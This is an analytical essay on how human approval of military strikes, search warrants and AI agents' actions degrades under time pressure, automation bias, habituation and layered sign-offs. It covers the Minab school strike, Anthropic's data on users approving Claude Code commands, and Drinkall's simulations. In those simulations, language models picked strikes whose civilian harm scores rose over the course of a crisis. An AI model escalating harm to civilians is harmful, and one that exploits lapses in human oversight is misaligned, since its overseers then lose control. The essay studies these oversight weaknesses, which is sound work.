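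Supporters of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court make the same argument. This American court hears government applications for secret surveillance of suspected spies and terrorists, usually with no opposing lawyer. It rejected 11 of more than 33,900 applications from 1979 to 2012, or about 0.03 per cent. In 2013 its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, answered the charge of rubber-stamping in letters to senators. He wrote that government lawyers normally submit a draft about a week ahead, that the court's lawyers question it, and that the government often revises or withdraws an application after hearing a judge's doubts. Over three months that year, 24.4 per cent of matters ended with substantive changes to the government's information or to the authority it received.

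The court's later annual figures support him. In 2017 it received 1,614 applications, denied 26 in full and 50 in part, and modified 391 orders. Changes need to be counted separately from refusals because the court fully refused only 1.6 per cent of applications but modified another 24 per cent.

Filtering and questions can still miss many errors and omissions. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general examined an application to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, and three renewals. The FBI and the department had vetted all four, and the court had approved them. The inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions. His staff then sampled 29 other applications. The FBI could produce supporting files for 25 of them, and the staff found apparent errors or unsupported facts in all 25, although the department later judged only a handful of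 these errors material. The judges could assess an application's reasoning, but they had no access to the underlying files and so could not check whether the FBI had left something out.

In Iraq, planners screened strikes for civilian harm, but the intelligence was the bigger weakness. They located some Iraqi leaders by tracking satellite phones, whose positions were accurate only to within 100 metres, so a target could be anywhere in an area of about 31,400 square metres. On 7 April 2003 a bomber dropped four 2,000-pound bombs on a house in the al-Mansur district of Baghdad, about 45 minutes after intelligence placed Saddam Hussein there. The intelligence was wrong, and the bombs killed an estimated 18 civilians. Human Rights Watch found that strikes on leaders failed repeatedly, yet commanders did not stop them during major combat. The continued strikes are stronger evidence of weak judgment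 than the fifty approvals, because an official who weighs such requests should become harder to persuade as failures accumulate.

### Three minutes per warrant

No military has published review times for strike requests on any scale, but Utah has comparable records for search warrants. A judge who reviews a warrant hears only from the police, deals with the same officers repeatedly, and often has to decide quickly. The largest study, *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, Harvard Law Review, 2025), covers about 33,500 applications that went to 119 Utah judges between March 2017 and January 2020. The state's electronic system logs, to the second, when a judge first opens an application and when the judge decides. The researchers matched those times with the text of the approved applications, but had no text for the refused ones because the agencies do not keep it.

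Of the warrant applications that police did not withdraw, judges approved over 93 per cent on first submission and 98 per cent eventually. The median review took three minutes and three seconds, and about one in ten took sixty seconds or less. These times overstate how long judges spent reading, because they include time spent editing the warrant and clicking through the system. Reviews were also quick before electronic filing, with a median of two minutes and twelve seconds across 84 warrant proceedings observed in a 1985 study.

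de Figueiredo and colleagues then compared time with length. The median approved application ran to 979 words, which an average adult would need about four minutes to read, while the median approval took two minutes and fifty seconds. Many reviews were too short for the judge to have read the whole document even at 650 words a minute. The correlation between length and review time was only 0.069, which the researchers treat as effectively zero. They conclude that judges often don't read applications carefully or in full.

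That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. If a judge opens an application and then goes to dinner, the review may be recorded as taking two hours, and a modest number of such cases can hide a pattern among ordinary reviews. The researchers removed only the 17 reviews that lasted more than sixty hours. Their figures by type of crime suggest that length does matter. Motor vehicle applications had a median of 659 words and took just under two minutes, while vice cases had a median of 1,416 words and took nearly four. Dividing median length by median time gives between 335 and 411 words a minute in all six categories. The researchers also found that length had a statistically significant effect once they controlled for other factors. The typical judge seems to skim at a fairly steady pace, but skimming is still a poor way to notice that an application omits a fact.

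Judges and lawyers who saw early results raised several objections, and the researchers tested most of them:

- Drink-driving warrants are formulaic and urgent, because the alcohol is leaving the suspect's blood. Without them the median approval time rises by only 21 seconds, to 3:11.
- Much of the text is boilerplate that an experienced judge can skip. The researchers used software to isolate the facts, which had a median length of 465 words. Many reviews were still too short to cover them.
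- Police often file near-identical applications for several suspects. Without close duplicates the median falls slightly, to 2:38.
- A judge who has already seen an application needs to check only the correction. Counting first submissions alone adds about two seconds to the median for all reviews.

The objection about boilerplate is stronger than the researchers allow. An average reader would get through 465 words in just under two minutes, so a judge who went straight to the facts could read them all within the median review time and still have time to think. A judge might also find enough evidence halfway through and stop. The researchers can't exclude this, but they reply that later facts can undermine earlier ones. None of these objections explains why some judges had a median review time of around one minute.

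Refusals took a median of nearly seven minutes, longer than approvals. In principle they should be quicker, because a judge checking for required elements can refuse as soon as one is missing. The researchers infer that judges expect to approve and slow down only when something looks wrong. But a judge who refuses must give a reason, and writing it takes some of the extra time. The Pentagon's counter-drone memorandum imposes a similar burden on officials who refuse.

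The most useful comparison is between judges. Some approved nearly every application, while others approved fewer than 80 per cent. In one district the slowest judges took nine or ten times as long as the fastest. Some of the spread in approval rates is luck, since some of the judges compared had made as few as 31 decisions. A judge who refused at the average rate of about 7 per cent would have about an 11 per cent chance of approving 31 in a row. But judges rotate through shifts, so over time they should see broadly similar applications, and large differences in their decisions must come partly from the judges themselves. Police officers told the researchers that they sometimes held an application back until a more favourable judge came on duty.

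Former prosecutors took about two minutes longer than other judges to review warrant applications and were less likely to approve them, which surprised the researchers. The researchers suggest that people who have prepared and defended warrants know where the weaknesses are. If that is right, a fleet commander who once drafted envelopes may be less likely to approve a flawed one.

de Figueiredo and colleagues don't know how many of the applications deserved refusal, so they cannot calculate how many bad ones got through. They did read a random sample of 231 approved warrants and found cases in which review had clearly failed. Reading a sample in this way comes closer to measuring judgment than either the approval rate or the clock.

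### How tempo uses up the minutes

The average time available for each request is the reviewers' total time divided by the number of requests. An official with two hours a day for approvals can give ten requests twelve minutes each, but 120 requests only one minute each. If a request arrives every four minutes and a proper review takes five, an official working for eight hours can review 96 of the 120 requests received. The other 24 would take two more hours. The headquarters can accept the delay, add reviewers, or have the official spend four minutes on each request, which has no drawback that anyone will notice that day.

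The most disputed figure for military reviews is twenty seconds per target, which the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine in April 2024. His article drew on six unnamed intelligence officers and described Lavender, a system that the Israeli military allegedly used to mark suspected militants in Gaza. The figure came from one officer, who said he handled dozens of targets a day. According to the officers, reviewers mainly checked that the target was a man, although they knew that about 10 per cent of the system's identifications were wrong. The military denied having an AI system that identifies militants. It described a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Neither side has published review logs that would settle the matter.

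Even if the officers are right, the length of the review matters less than what it checked. Sixty reviews of twenty seconds each would take twenty minutes of an officer's daily shift, so lack of time explains the speed only if other duties filled the rest. The reported check was whether the target was a man, and a civilian man whom the system had mistaken for a militant would pass it however long the officer took.

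### The first day of the Iran war

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war that began on 28 February 2026. A single official reviewing 1,000 targets in that time, without sleep, would have had 86 seconds for each. Spending ten minutes on each target would take about 167 hours, or fourteen people each working one twelve-hour shift. These figures show the scale of the task, not actual review times, because staffs prepare first-day targets beforehand and divide them among many people.

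*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) provides more direct evidence from officials involved in an internal Pentagon inquiry. They said that in past conflicts, staffs took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets. Before the attack on Iran, staffs condensed much of that work into several minutes with Maven Smart System, Palantir's decision-support system, which combines more than 150 sources of data. The White House's demand for an overwhelming opening assault shortened the time for settling targets.

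One of the targets was a primary school in the southern town of Minab, where two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian officials put the toll above 175, according to Stewart and Zengerle (2026) of Reuters. The Pentagon had not released its report by late September, so the account below relies largely on unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg. The Los Angeles Times carried Bloomberg's report.

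The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound, and the targeting database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Commercial satellite images show a wall separating it from the base by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings in 2018. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main database. The old entry went into Maven with the other candidates and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

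No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site. These reviews were not mandatory but had become routine before Defense Secretary Hegseth cut the teams that did them. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, although Talking Points Memo reports that the command refilled a few posts for the Iran campaign. The officials could not tell whether a review would have caught the mistake.

The military's public explanation is less detailed. Stewart and Zengerle report that in May the head of Central Command called the inquiry "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base. In September, United Nations investigators concluded that there were reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime, and said that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence." The White House dismissed their report. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran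 school strike* cites a CNN report that the military also held up a separate intelligence review of the strike.

The officials said haste contributed to the disaster, but more time alone might not have prevented it. The database had mislabeled the school for nearly ten years, so a reviewer with an hour and the same file would still have read "Revolutionary Guard facility." A recent photograph might have shown the football pitch, even to a reviewer with only five minutes. A casualty threshold probably wouldn't have helped either, because it sends only strikes with high estimates to senior officials, and the estimate for a supposed military building was presumably low.

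In the Minab case, a defective request passed every stage, which no refusal rate can show. The case doesn't show which reviewers would have signed anything and which never had the evidence, and a single case can't show how often this happened. There are signs that the problem was wider. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that searches target files for disqualifying facts, and it has already caught some anomalies, according to an unnamed person quoted in the Los Angeles Times article.

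### One review for many engagements

Pre-authorization appears to solve the shortage of time. Suppose the fleet commander needs ten minutes to judge each attack. Four attacks would take her forty minutes, all at moments when the enemy might be about to fire. If she instead approves an envelope that permits four engagements, she can review it for an hour the day before, and the boats need none of her time when they find a target. That hour allows fifteen minutes for each engagement, but it would allow only 18 seconds for each if the envelope permitted 200.

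Dividing the hour this way is crude, since she is judging one policy and not 200 separate attacks. But it shows how a thorough review of a broad envelope can leave very little human attention for each attack. It also shows why the cap matters so much. Raising it from four to 200 is a trivial edit, but the commander would then need far more than an hour to give each attack the same attention as before.

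The single review also has to be more accurate. Suppose she judges four attacks one at a time, 2 per cent of requests are bad, and she misses a fifth of the bad ones. The expected number of bad attacks is 4 × 0.02 × 0.2, or 0.016. Now suppose she approves all four in one envelope, and a defect in the envelope spoils every attack under it. If envelopes are defective as often as single requests are bad, the expected number is the same, but the bad attacks come four at a time. An envelope is more likely to contain a mistake, though, because it has to be right for every place in the box and every hour of three days. If 10 per cent of envelopes are defective and she still misses a fifth of those, the expected number of bad attacks is 0.08, five times as many. To get back to 0.016, she would have to catch 96 per cent of defective envelopes instead of 80.

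She also loses later chances to catch a mistake. With separate requests, she might overlook the ferry route on the first attack and notice it on the third, or ask why the first target turned out to be a trawler. Under an envelope, she sees nothing more until the boats report or the staff asks for a renewal. She should therefore spend her review time on what all the attacks have in common, such as the classifier's error rate, the traffic forecast and the age of the intelligence, because a mistake in any of these affects every attack.

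Broad approvals are also harder to audit. A commander who signs a new envelope every three days makes about 120 decisions a year. If she never refuses, it will take two and a half years, longer than many officers stay in one command, to reach the 300 approvals needed to rule out a refusal rate above 1 per cent. Even then her superiors would not know how many of the envelopes were bad. They could learn more, and much sooner, from the changes she demanded or from test requests seeded with a known defect that she ought to find.

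## Deference to machine advice and the effect of repetition

An hour of review is worth less if the fleet commander spends it confirming software output. For the boats' mission, a decision-support system might forecast the civilian traffic, estimate the number of missile craft and suggest where to draw the box. The lawyer and staff officers who check the request would work from the same forecast, so several people could approve the request without anyone questioning the forecast.

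### Trusting advice too much or too little

Automation bias leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system issued no alert (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, *What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). The commander makes an error of commission if she accepts a box that the software has drawn across a ferry route, although the ferry timetable is in her file. She makes an error of omission if the software fails to highlight a shipping lane, as it should, and she doesn't look for unmarked ones herself. The Central Command staff who expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence before the Minab strike were at risk of an error of omission.

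Omissions are probably harder for an approving official to avoid. She can compare a wrong recommendation with other evidence, but when a warning is missing, she has to think of the danger herself.

A whole unit can also get used to leaving decisions to a machine. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 in which faults in the Patriot air-defence system's automated tracking and identification contributed to three deaths. The established practice had been to default to the automated settings.

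People also make the opposite error, called algorithm aversion, when they reject a machine's advice in favour of their own judgment despite evidence that the machine is more reliable. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In Kahn and colleagues' account, the crew had rejected a correct identification by the ship's Aegis system. A commander who ignored a sound warning about fishing traffic because she distrusted software would make the same kind of mistake.

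More reliable software can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A likely reason is that people stop checking a good system because checking takes effort and almost never turns up an error.

Better software can still reduce harm overall, even if reviewers check its work less carefully. Suppose one system makes errors in 10 per cent of its drafts, and a wary reviewer catches 80 per cent of them. Out of 1,000 drafts, 20 bad ones get through. A better system errs in 1 per cent of drafts, but the reviewer trusts it more and catches only 10 per cent of its errors, so nine bad drafts get through. But if the navy takes the better system to an unfamiliar coast where it errs in 10 per cent of drafts, and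 the reviewer trusts it as much as before and still catches only 10 per cent of its errors, 90 bad drafts get through. Light checking was reasonable while the system was accurate, but it also makes the reviewer unlikely to notice when accuracy falls.

### The West Point experiment

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. They had invited all 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course and offered bonus marks worth 0.1 per cent of the course total. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from an earlier survey, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

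Participants had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each aircraft. After each answer, they usually received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described some algorithms and analysts as extensively tested and trained and others as still in testing. They also randomized whether the recommendation was right.

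The study measured automation bias using the AI advice given in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed bad advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting good advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted probability of following bad advice when it was given | 8.3% | 18.2% |

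The adjusted figures are about twice as high because they cover only the trials with bad advice, whereas the 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are shares of all the trials, including those with good advice. If half of the cadets' 516 trials had bad advice, they followed it in 20 out of 258, or 7.8 per cent. The same calculation for the public gives 18 per cent. So the statistical adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and background in AI changes little. The higher figures are the relevant ones for an approving official because they estimate how often people follow the software's advice when it is wrong. For the cadets the estimate is about one time in twelve, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.4 to 12.1 per cent.

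Even these figures include trials in which people had already misidentified the aircraft, so the bad advice agreed with them. In practice rounds the cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and the public 52 per cent, barely better than chance. If they did as well in the easier test rounds, bad advice contradicted a correct answer in about 199 of the cadets' trials and 414 of the public's. On that assumption, the cadets gave up a correct answer in about 10 per cent of those trials and the public in about 35 per cent. These estimates are rough, since people may do worse with a time limit.

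The figures for rejecting good advice need more caution. If about 258 of the cadets' trials had good advice, 229 rejections would mean that they turned down 89 per cent of it, which is hard to believe of people who were usually right to begin with. The count seems to include cadets who had already given the answer the software recommended and so had no reason to change it. The figures can't really support Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that the two groups were about equally averse to algorithms, because the count doesn't separate people who overruled good advice from people who agreed with it.

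The cadets followed bad advice less often, but the reason is less clear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may have helped, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets scored much higher on an index of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience, yet in the regression this index did not predict who followed bad advice. Practice scores did not predict it either, but this is weak evidence that skill doesn't matter, because skilled people have more correct answers to abandon but may abandon them less readily, and these effects could cancel out. The public survey was also conducted in 2022, three years before the cadets' survey, and covered nine countries.

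The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. The researchers had randomized this description separately from whether the advice was right, so it was no guide to accuracy in the experiment. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as good calibration, and it would be sensible in ordinary life. A fleet commander who hears that the traffic forecast comes from "extensively tested" software may defer to it as the cadets did.

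### Where the experiment came from

The aircraft task comes from Horowitz and Kahn's earlier study of about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Horowitz and Kahn expected people with no background in AI to distrust it, people with a little to trust it too much, and people with the most to rely on it about as much as they should. They drew on the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with slight knowledge to overestimate how much they know.

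The results roughly matched the prediction. Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least background in AI changed their answer after 20 per cent of AI recommendations. The rate rose to 25 per cent as background increased, then fell to 16 per cent among people with the most. But they counted every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so the experts may have resisted bad advice or may have ignored good advice too. Likewise, a fleet commander who rarely changes her mind after reading a software forecast might be weighing it carefully or might just be stubborn.

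People also changed their answers more often for a human adviser than for an AI when the adviser was extensively trained, but more often for the AI when the adviser was still in training. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may prefer even unfinished software to a half-trained analyst. If officers share this preference, calling a planning tool a prototype may not make them as wary as its makers intend.

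There is little evidence about serving officers. Kahn and colleagues describe their cadet study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They also cite surveys by Paul Lushenko, one of them with Robert Sparrow, that suggest some military respondents trust AI in theory but are conservative about how armed forces should use it. These surveys don't measure how officers act when a machine's advice conflicts with their own judgment. Kahn and colleagues want similar experiments with non-commissioned officers and with mid-career and senior officers. Fleet commanders have decades more experience than cadets, but nobody has measured whether this makes them harder to mislead.

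### Reviewing in a hurry

The evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes people rely more on machines. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2008 study by Rice and colleagues that found more reliance under time pressure and a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey that found less. Time pressure might be expected to increase reliance because it leaves people less attention for checking. One possible reason for the different findings is that using advice also takes time. A person with three seconds to assess an aircraft may do better to look at it than to read the software's assessment.

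Rosbach and colleagues ran an experiment with 28 trained pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimates available. Each time, they assessed half of the images under time pressure. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7 per cent of cases an expert replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one after seeing bad advice. Time pressure didn't make these errors more frequent, but it made them larger and made the experts rely more on the AI. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

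The pathologists were giving a number, so the advice could also pull them part of the way. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. A common measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. In a related statistical model for the pathologists, the AI's estimate had almost as much influence as the expert's own, and the AI's influence grew under time pressure.

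Most limits in a mission envelope are numbers too. Suppose the fleet commander would have chosen a 48-hour mission on her own, but the software proposes 96 hours and she approves 72. The weight of advice is (72 − 48) ÷ (96 − 48), or 0.5. In the records, she has cut the request by a quarter, which looks like independent judgment, but the mission is 50% longer than the one she would have chosen.

Moving towards the draft is not necessarily a mistake. Rosbach and colleagues note that going halfway can be rational when the advice is well intentioned and independent of one's own estimate, and that people on average move only about 30 per cent of the way. But a headquarters can't calculate how much weight the commander gave the draft unless she writes down her own figure before seeing it, and she normally has no reason to do so.

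### When defects are rare

Habituation can weaken a review even when nobody is in a hurry. As a response becomes routine, people pay less attention to what prompts it. If nearly every envelope the fleet commander receives is sound, she gets little practice at finding a bad one and has little reason to expect one.

Visual search experiments show how large the effect can be. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport screeners search X-rays of luggage. People missed about 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and about 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. People who seldom find anything tend to stop looking sooner and answer "nothing there" more readily.

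The careful official in the earlier example caught 80 per cent of bad requests, however many there were. The search experiments suggest that this rate might fall as bad requests become rarer, so good filtering by the staff would make the final review less effective. Suppose the fleet commander misses defects at the same rates as Wolfe's participants. If half of 1,000 requests are bad, she misses 35 of them, or 7 per cent. If the staff cuts the bad ones to 1 in 100, she misses 30 per cent of them. Filtering still leaves far fewer bad missions, but she catches a smaller share of those that reach her. Bad requests that get past her staff are also likely to be the hardest to spot.

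Some of these misses are slips by people who have fallen into a rhythm. In 2007 Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let participants correct their previous answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. Wolfe's group later found that many remained when the images were more complex. A commander who can reread an envelope before it takes effect can also correct a slip, but rereading won't help if she never thought to look for the ferry route.

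### Approving an AI agent's requests

AI coding agents provide newer evidence about repeated approval. Claude Code, made by the American company Anthropic, writes and runs software for its users. In manual mode, it asks for permission before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of these requests. Utah judges eventually approve search warrants at a similar rate. Both rates are hard to interpret without knowing how many requests deserved refusal.

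Anthropic also ran a test that avoids this problem. In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, it replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

This is the most direct evidence here that repetition weakens approval, but it has flaws. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who click through requests quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 of them. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but they worked in a test environment with none of their own projects at risk. Anthropic published the results to justify a product change that replaces most human approvals with an automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same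 commands.

Anthropic reports a very different figure for plans. Users reject 39 per cent of those the agent presents before starting work. A plan is closer than a single command to a mission envelope, because it covers many actions that the user hasn't seen yet. The figure gives some support to pre-authorization, since people may examine one substantial proposal more closely than each of a hundred small ones. But many users probably reject a plan because they want a different design, which they can request in a short reply. Anthropic doesn't report a test with dangerous plans, so it isn't known how many its users would catch.

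Users can also approve a whole category of commands in advance. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. About 5 per cent of users allowed every command. Another 43 per cent had rules that covered a whole programming language, such as Python. Anthropic considers this nearly equivalent to allowing every command, because a Python program can do almost anything. A rule that mentions only Python therefore looks narrower than it is, as does an envelope that covers "any armed small craft".

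People supervise an AI agent differently as they gain experience with it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to more than 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users switch from approving each step to watching and intervening. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is less favourable, noting that they don't intervene much more often.

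Both descriptions fit a rise of four percentage points. Some interruptions are clearly oversight, but users made 17 per cent of all interruptions because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 per cent because they already had enough help to carry on alone. People who disliked the agent probably stopped using it long before session 750, so the experienced users may have been more trusting from the start.

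Some of this probably applies to armed forces. A staff officer who checks dozens of routine requests in a shift is in much the same position as the testers. Like the programmers, the officer would save effort by replacing those requests with one broad permission. A fleet commander faces less repetition, because at one envelope every three days, she would take five months to review 50. A lawyer and other officers read each request before she does, and she is accountable for the result.

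The programmers' move from approving actions to watching them is less suitable for the fleet commander. A programmer can stop the agent and usually undo what it did. Anthropic classified only 0.8 per cent of agents' actions on its public programming interface as apparently irreversible. The commander can't undo a missile strike or interrupt boats that have lost their link. Programmers also tend to find out quickly when a command went wrong, while she may never learn that a vessel her boats sank was a trawler. She therefore can't count on monitoring after launch to make up for reduced scrutiny before it.

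### The gap in the evidence

None of these experiments tests how an official approves a mission envelope that software helped draft. The cadets and the public identified one aircraft at a time, within seconds. The pathologists estimated one percentage per image, and Anthropic's testers approved or refused one command. An envelope contains several interacting limits, any of which the approving official can change, and its faults may not appear until days later.

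*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes Thunderforge, a Pentagon project to build software that would draft operations plans and orders and test courses of action in automated wargames. Drinkall also ran three language models, since superseded, through 90 simulated crises. The average civilian harm score for the strikes they chose rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the later ones. No person reviewed those choices, so the simulations can't show whether an officer would have noticed the increase.

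A useful experiment would give experienced officers a full request, with maps, traffic data, intelligence and legal advice, and enough time to read it. Some officers would write down their own limits before seeing a draft, so that the researchers could calculate the weight of advice for the area, the period and every other number. Others would see the draft first, as they normally do. Everyone would get the same draft, but the researchers would tell half of each group that software had written it and the other half that a staff officer had. Any difference in how the two halves treated the draft would then come from the supposed author.

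The researchers would also need to plant defects in some drafts and leave others sound, because an officer who rejected everything would catch every defect. They could test for errors of commission with a box that crosses a ferry route shown elsewhere in the file, and for errors of omission with a draft that fails to mention the start of the fishing season. To study habituation, they would make defects common for some officers and rare for others, and compare how officers review the first and tenth envelopes in a series.

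Planted defects may be easier to notice than the ones that software actually makes. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article on software security, proposes a ratio that would show the difference:

ratio = share of the drafter's own flaws that the reviewer misses ÷ share of independently planted flaws that the reviewer misses

A ratio of 1 means the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the drafter's, and a higher ratio means they tend to fail in the same cases. Suppose half of the missions are on the open sea and half are off a crowded coast. The software drafts a flawed envelope 2 per cent of the time for the open sea and 18 per cent for the coast, or 10 per cent on average. The commander misses 10 per cent of flaws planted in open-sea envelopes and 50 per cent of those planted in coastal ones, or 30 per cent on average. She will approve a flawed envelope 4.6 per cent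 of the time, rather than the 3 per cent obtained by multiplying the two averages, because the software errs most often where she is worst at noticing. She misses 46 per cent of its flaws but only 30 per cent of the planted ones, a ratio of about 1.5.

Ghanem adds that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it. The ratio should therefore be lower for officers who write down their own limits first. If it isn't, the likely cause is something the officers and the software share, such as a faulty traffic forecast.

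Such an experiment would take a lot of officers' time, whereas the cadets finished their survey in a median of 12 minutes. To detect reliably whether officers catch 80 per cent of defects in one kind of draft but only 70 per cent in another, the researchers would need about 290 defective envelopes of each kind. If one envelope in ten were defective and each took an hour to review, the officers would need about 5,800 hours.

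## Why more signatures do not always mean more judgment

Most requests go through more than one reviewer. Before the fleet commander sees the boats' envelope, her lawyer and several staff officers have cleared it, and a riskier envelope might go above her to a minister. Extra signatures make mistakes less likely, but only to the extent that the people signing examine the request themselves.

### The arithmetic of several signers

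Suppose three officials each miss 30 per cent of defective envelopes, and an envelope needs all three signatures. If their misses are independent, 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 per cent, of defective envelopes get through. A headquarters where someone is often away might instead accept any two of the three signatures. A defective envelope then passes whenever at least two officials miss the defect, which happens 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or 21.6 per cent, of the time. If the later officials sign whatever the first one signed, 30 per cent get through, the same as if the first official had signed alone.

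Requiring more signatures also stops more sound missions. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that each official wrongly refuses 5 per cent of sound envelopes.

| Arrangement | Defective envelopes approved | Sound envelopes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One signer | 30% | 5% |
| Three independent signers, all required | 2.7% | 14.3% |
| Three independent signers, any two suffice | 21.6% | 0.7% |
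| Three signers, later ones follow the first | 30% | 5% |

Commanders may like the two-out-of-three rule because it blocks hardly any sound missions, but it lets through eight times as many defective ones as the strict rule.

Officials can lose most of the benefit of extra signatures even if they copy one another only some of the time. If the later two rely on the first for half of all envelopes and check the other half independently, about 16 per cent of defective envelopes pass, six times the figure for full independence.

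### Seven approvals for the USS Pueblo

On 23 January 1968 North Korean patrol boats fired on the USS Pueblo, a small American ship collecting signals intelligence off North Korea's east coast, and captured it in international waters. North Korea held the crew until December. The Pueblo's mission was to listen, not to attack, but the request for it resembled a mission envelope. The request set out patrol areas, dates of 8 January to 4 February and a closest approach of 13 nautical miles to land, and it rated the risk to the ship as minimal.

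The State Department's *Telephone Conversation Between President Johnson and Secretary of Defense McNamara* traces the request through seven approvals in its editors' notes. In Washington it went first to the Joint Reconnaissance Center, a Pentagon office whose staff came from the armed services, the intelligence agencies, the State Department and the defense secretary's office. The Center compiled a monthly schedule of reconnaissance missions for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services. Civilian approval came from the 303 Committee, a small group of senior officials that also approved covert operations.

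| Date | Who approved | What happened to the "minimal" rating |
|---|---|---|
| By mid-December 1967 | Rear Admiral Frank Johnson, naval forces in Japan | He set it |
| About 17 December | Admiral John Hyland, Pacific Fleet | He sent the request up with the rating intact |
| 23 December | Admiral Sharp, Pacific Command | He adopted it in his request to the Joint Chiefs |
| 23–27 December | Joint Reconnaissance Center | Its staff left it unchanged |
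| 29 December | The Joint Chiefs' operations deputies | They left it unchanged |
| 29 December | Paul Nitze, Deputy Secretary of Defense | He approved the whole schedule |
| 29 December | 303 Committee | Members noted possible serious harassment but approved the whole schedule |

Rear Admiral Johnson's staff had written the plan, so he was grading the risk of his own request. He based his grade on the ship staying in international waters. Sharp repeated that reason in one sentence of his message to the Joint Chiefs, which the National Security Agency, America's signals intelligence service, released in 2012. The message also lists the mission's purposes, including finding out how the communist side would react to an undisguised intelligence ship near its coast. Anyone who read the two passages together might have asked how the Navy could be confident of a mild reaction when the mission was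 partly meant to find out what the reaction would be.

By then few people were reading the monthly schedule closely. The January schedule was a book with broad information on every mission planned for the month. The Joint Chiefs received it on Wednesday 27 December and left it to their deputies instead of discussing it at their usual Friday meeting. Many senior officials were away for the holidays, and substitutes did much of the reviewing. In their message of early January, the Joint Chiefs approved three Pacific requests, including the Pueblo's, in a single short sentence.

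The 303 Committee did consider more than the rating, since its members recognized that the ship might face serious harassment. They approved the mission anyway, and the sailing orders kept the 13-mile limit.

### The warning that arrived on the last day

The NSA also raised doubts on 29 December, in a message to the Joint Reconnaissance Center that quoted the risk rating and listed reasons to question it. North Korea had badly damaged an American aircraft more than 35 nautical miles offshore in April 1965, and its coastal guns had sunk a South Korean naval vessel in January 1967. But the NSA added that it had no evidence of North Korean vessels harassing anyone more than 12 miles from the coast, and that it did not mean to criticize the Navy's proposal.

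Extra layers of review took judgment out of the NSA's warning about the USS Pueblo's patrol. *Lessons from the Capture of the USS Pueblo* (Mobley, 2015) includes an account from Eugene Sheck, an NSA officer who had helped plan the mission. According to Sheck, a junior analyst wrote a strident first draft that recommended cancelling the patrol. Reviewers inside the agency softened it as it moved up because they didn't want to interfere in a Navy mission. They also cut the list of recipients.

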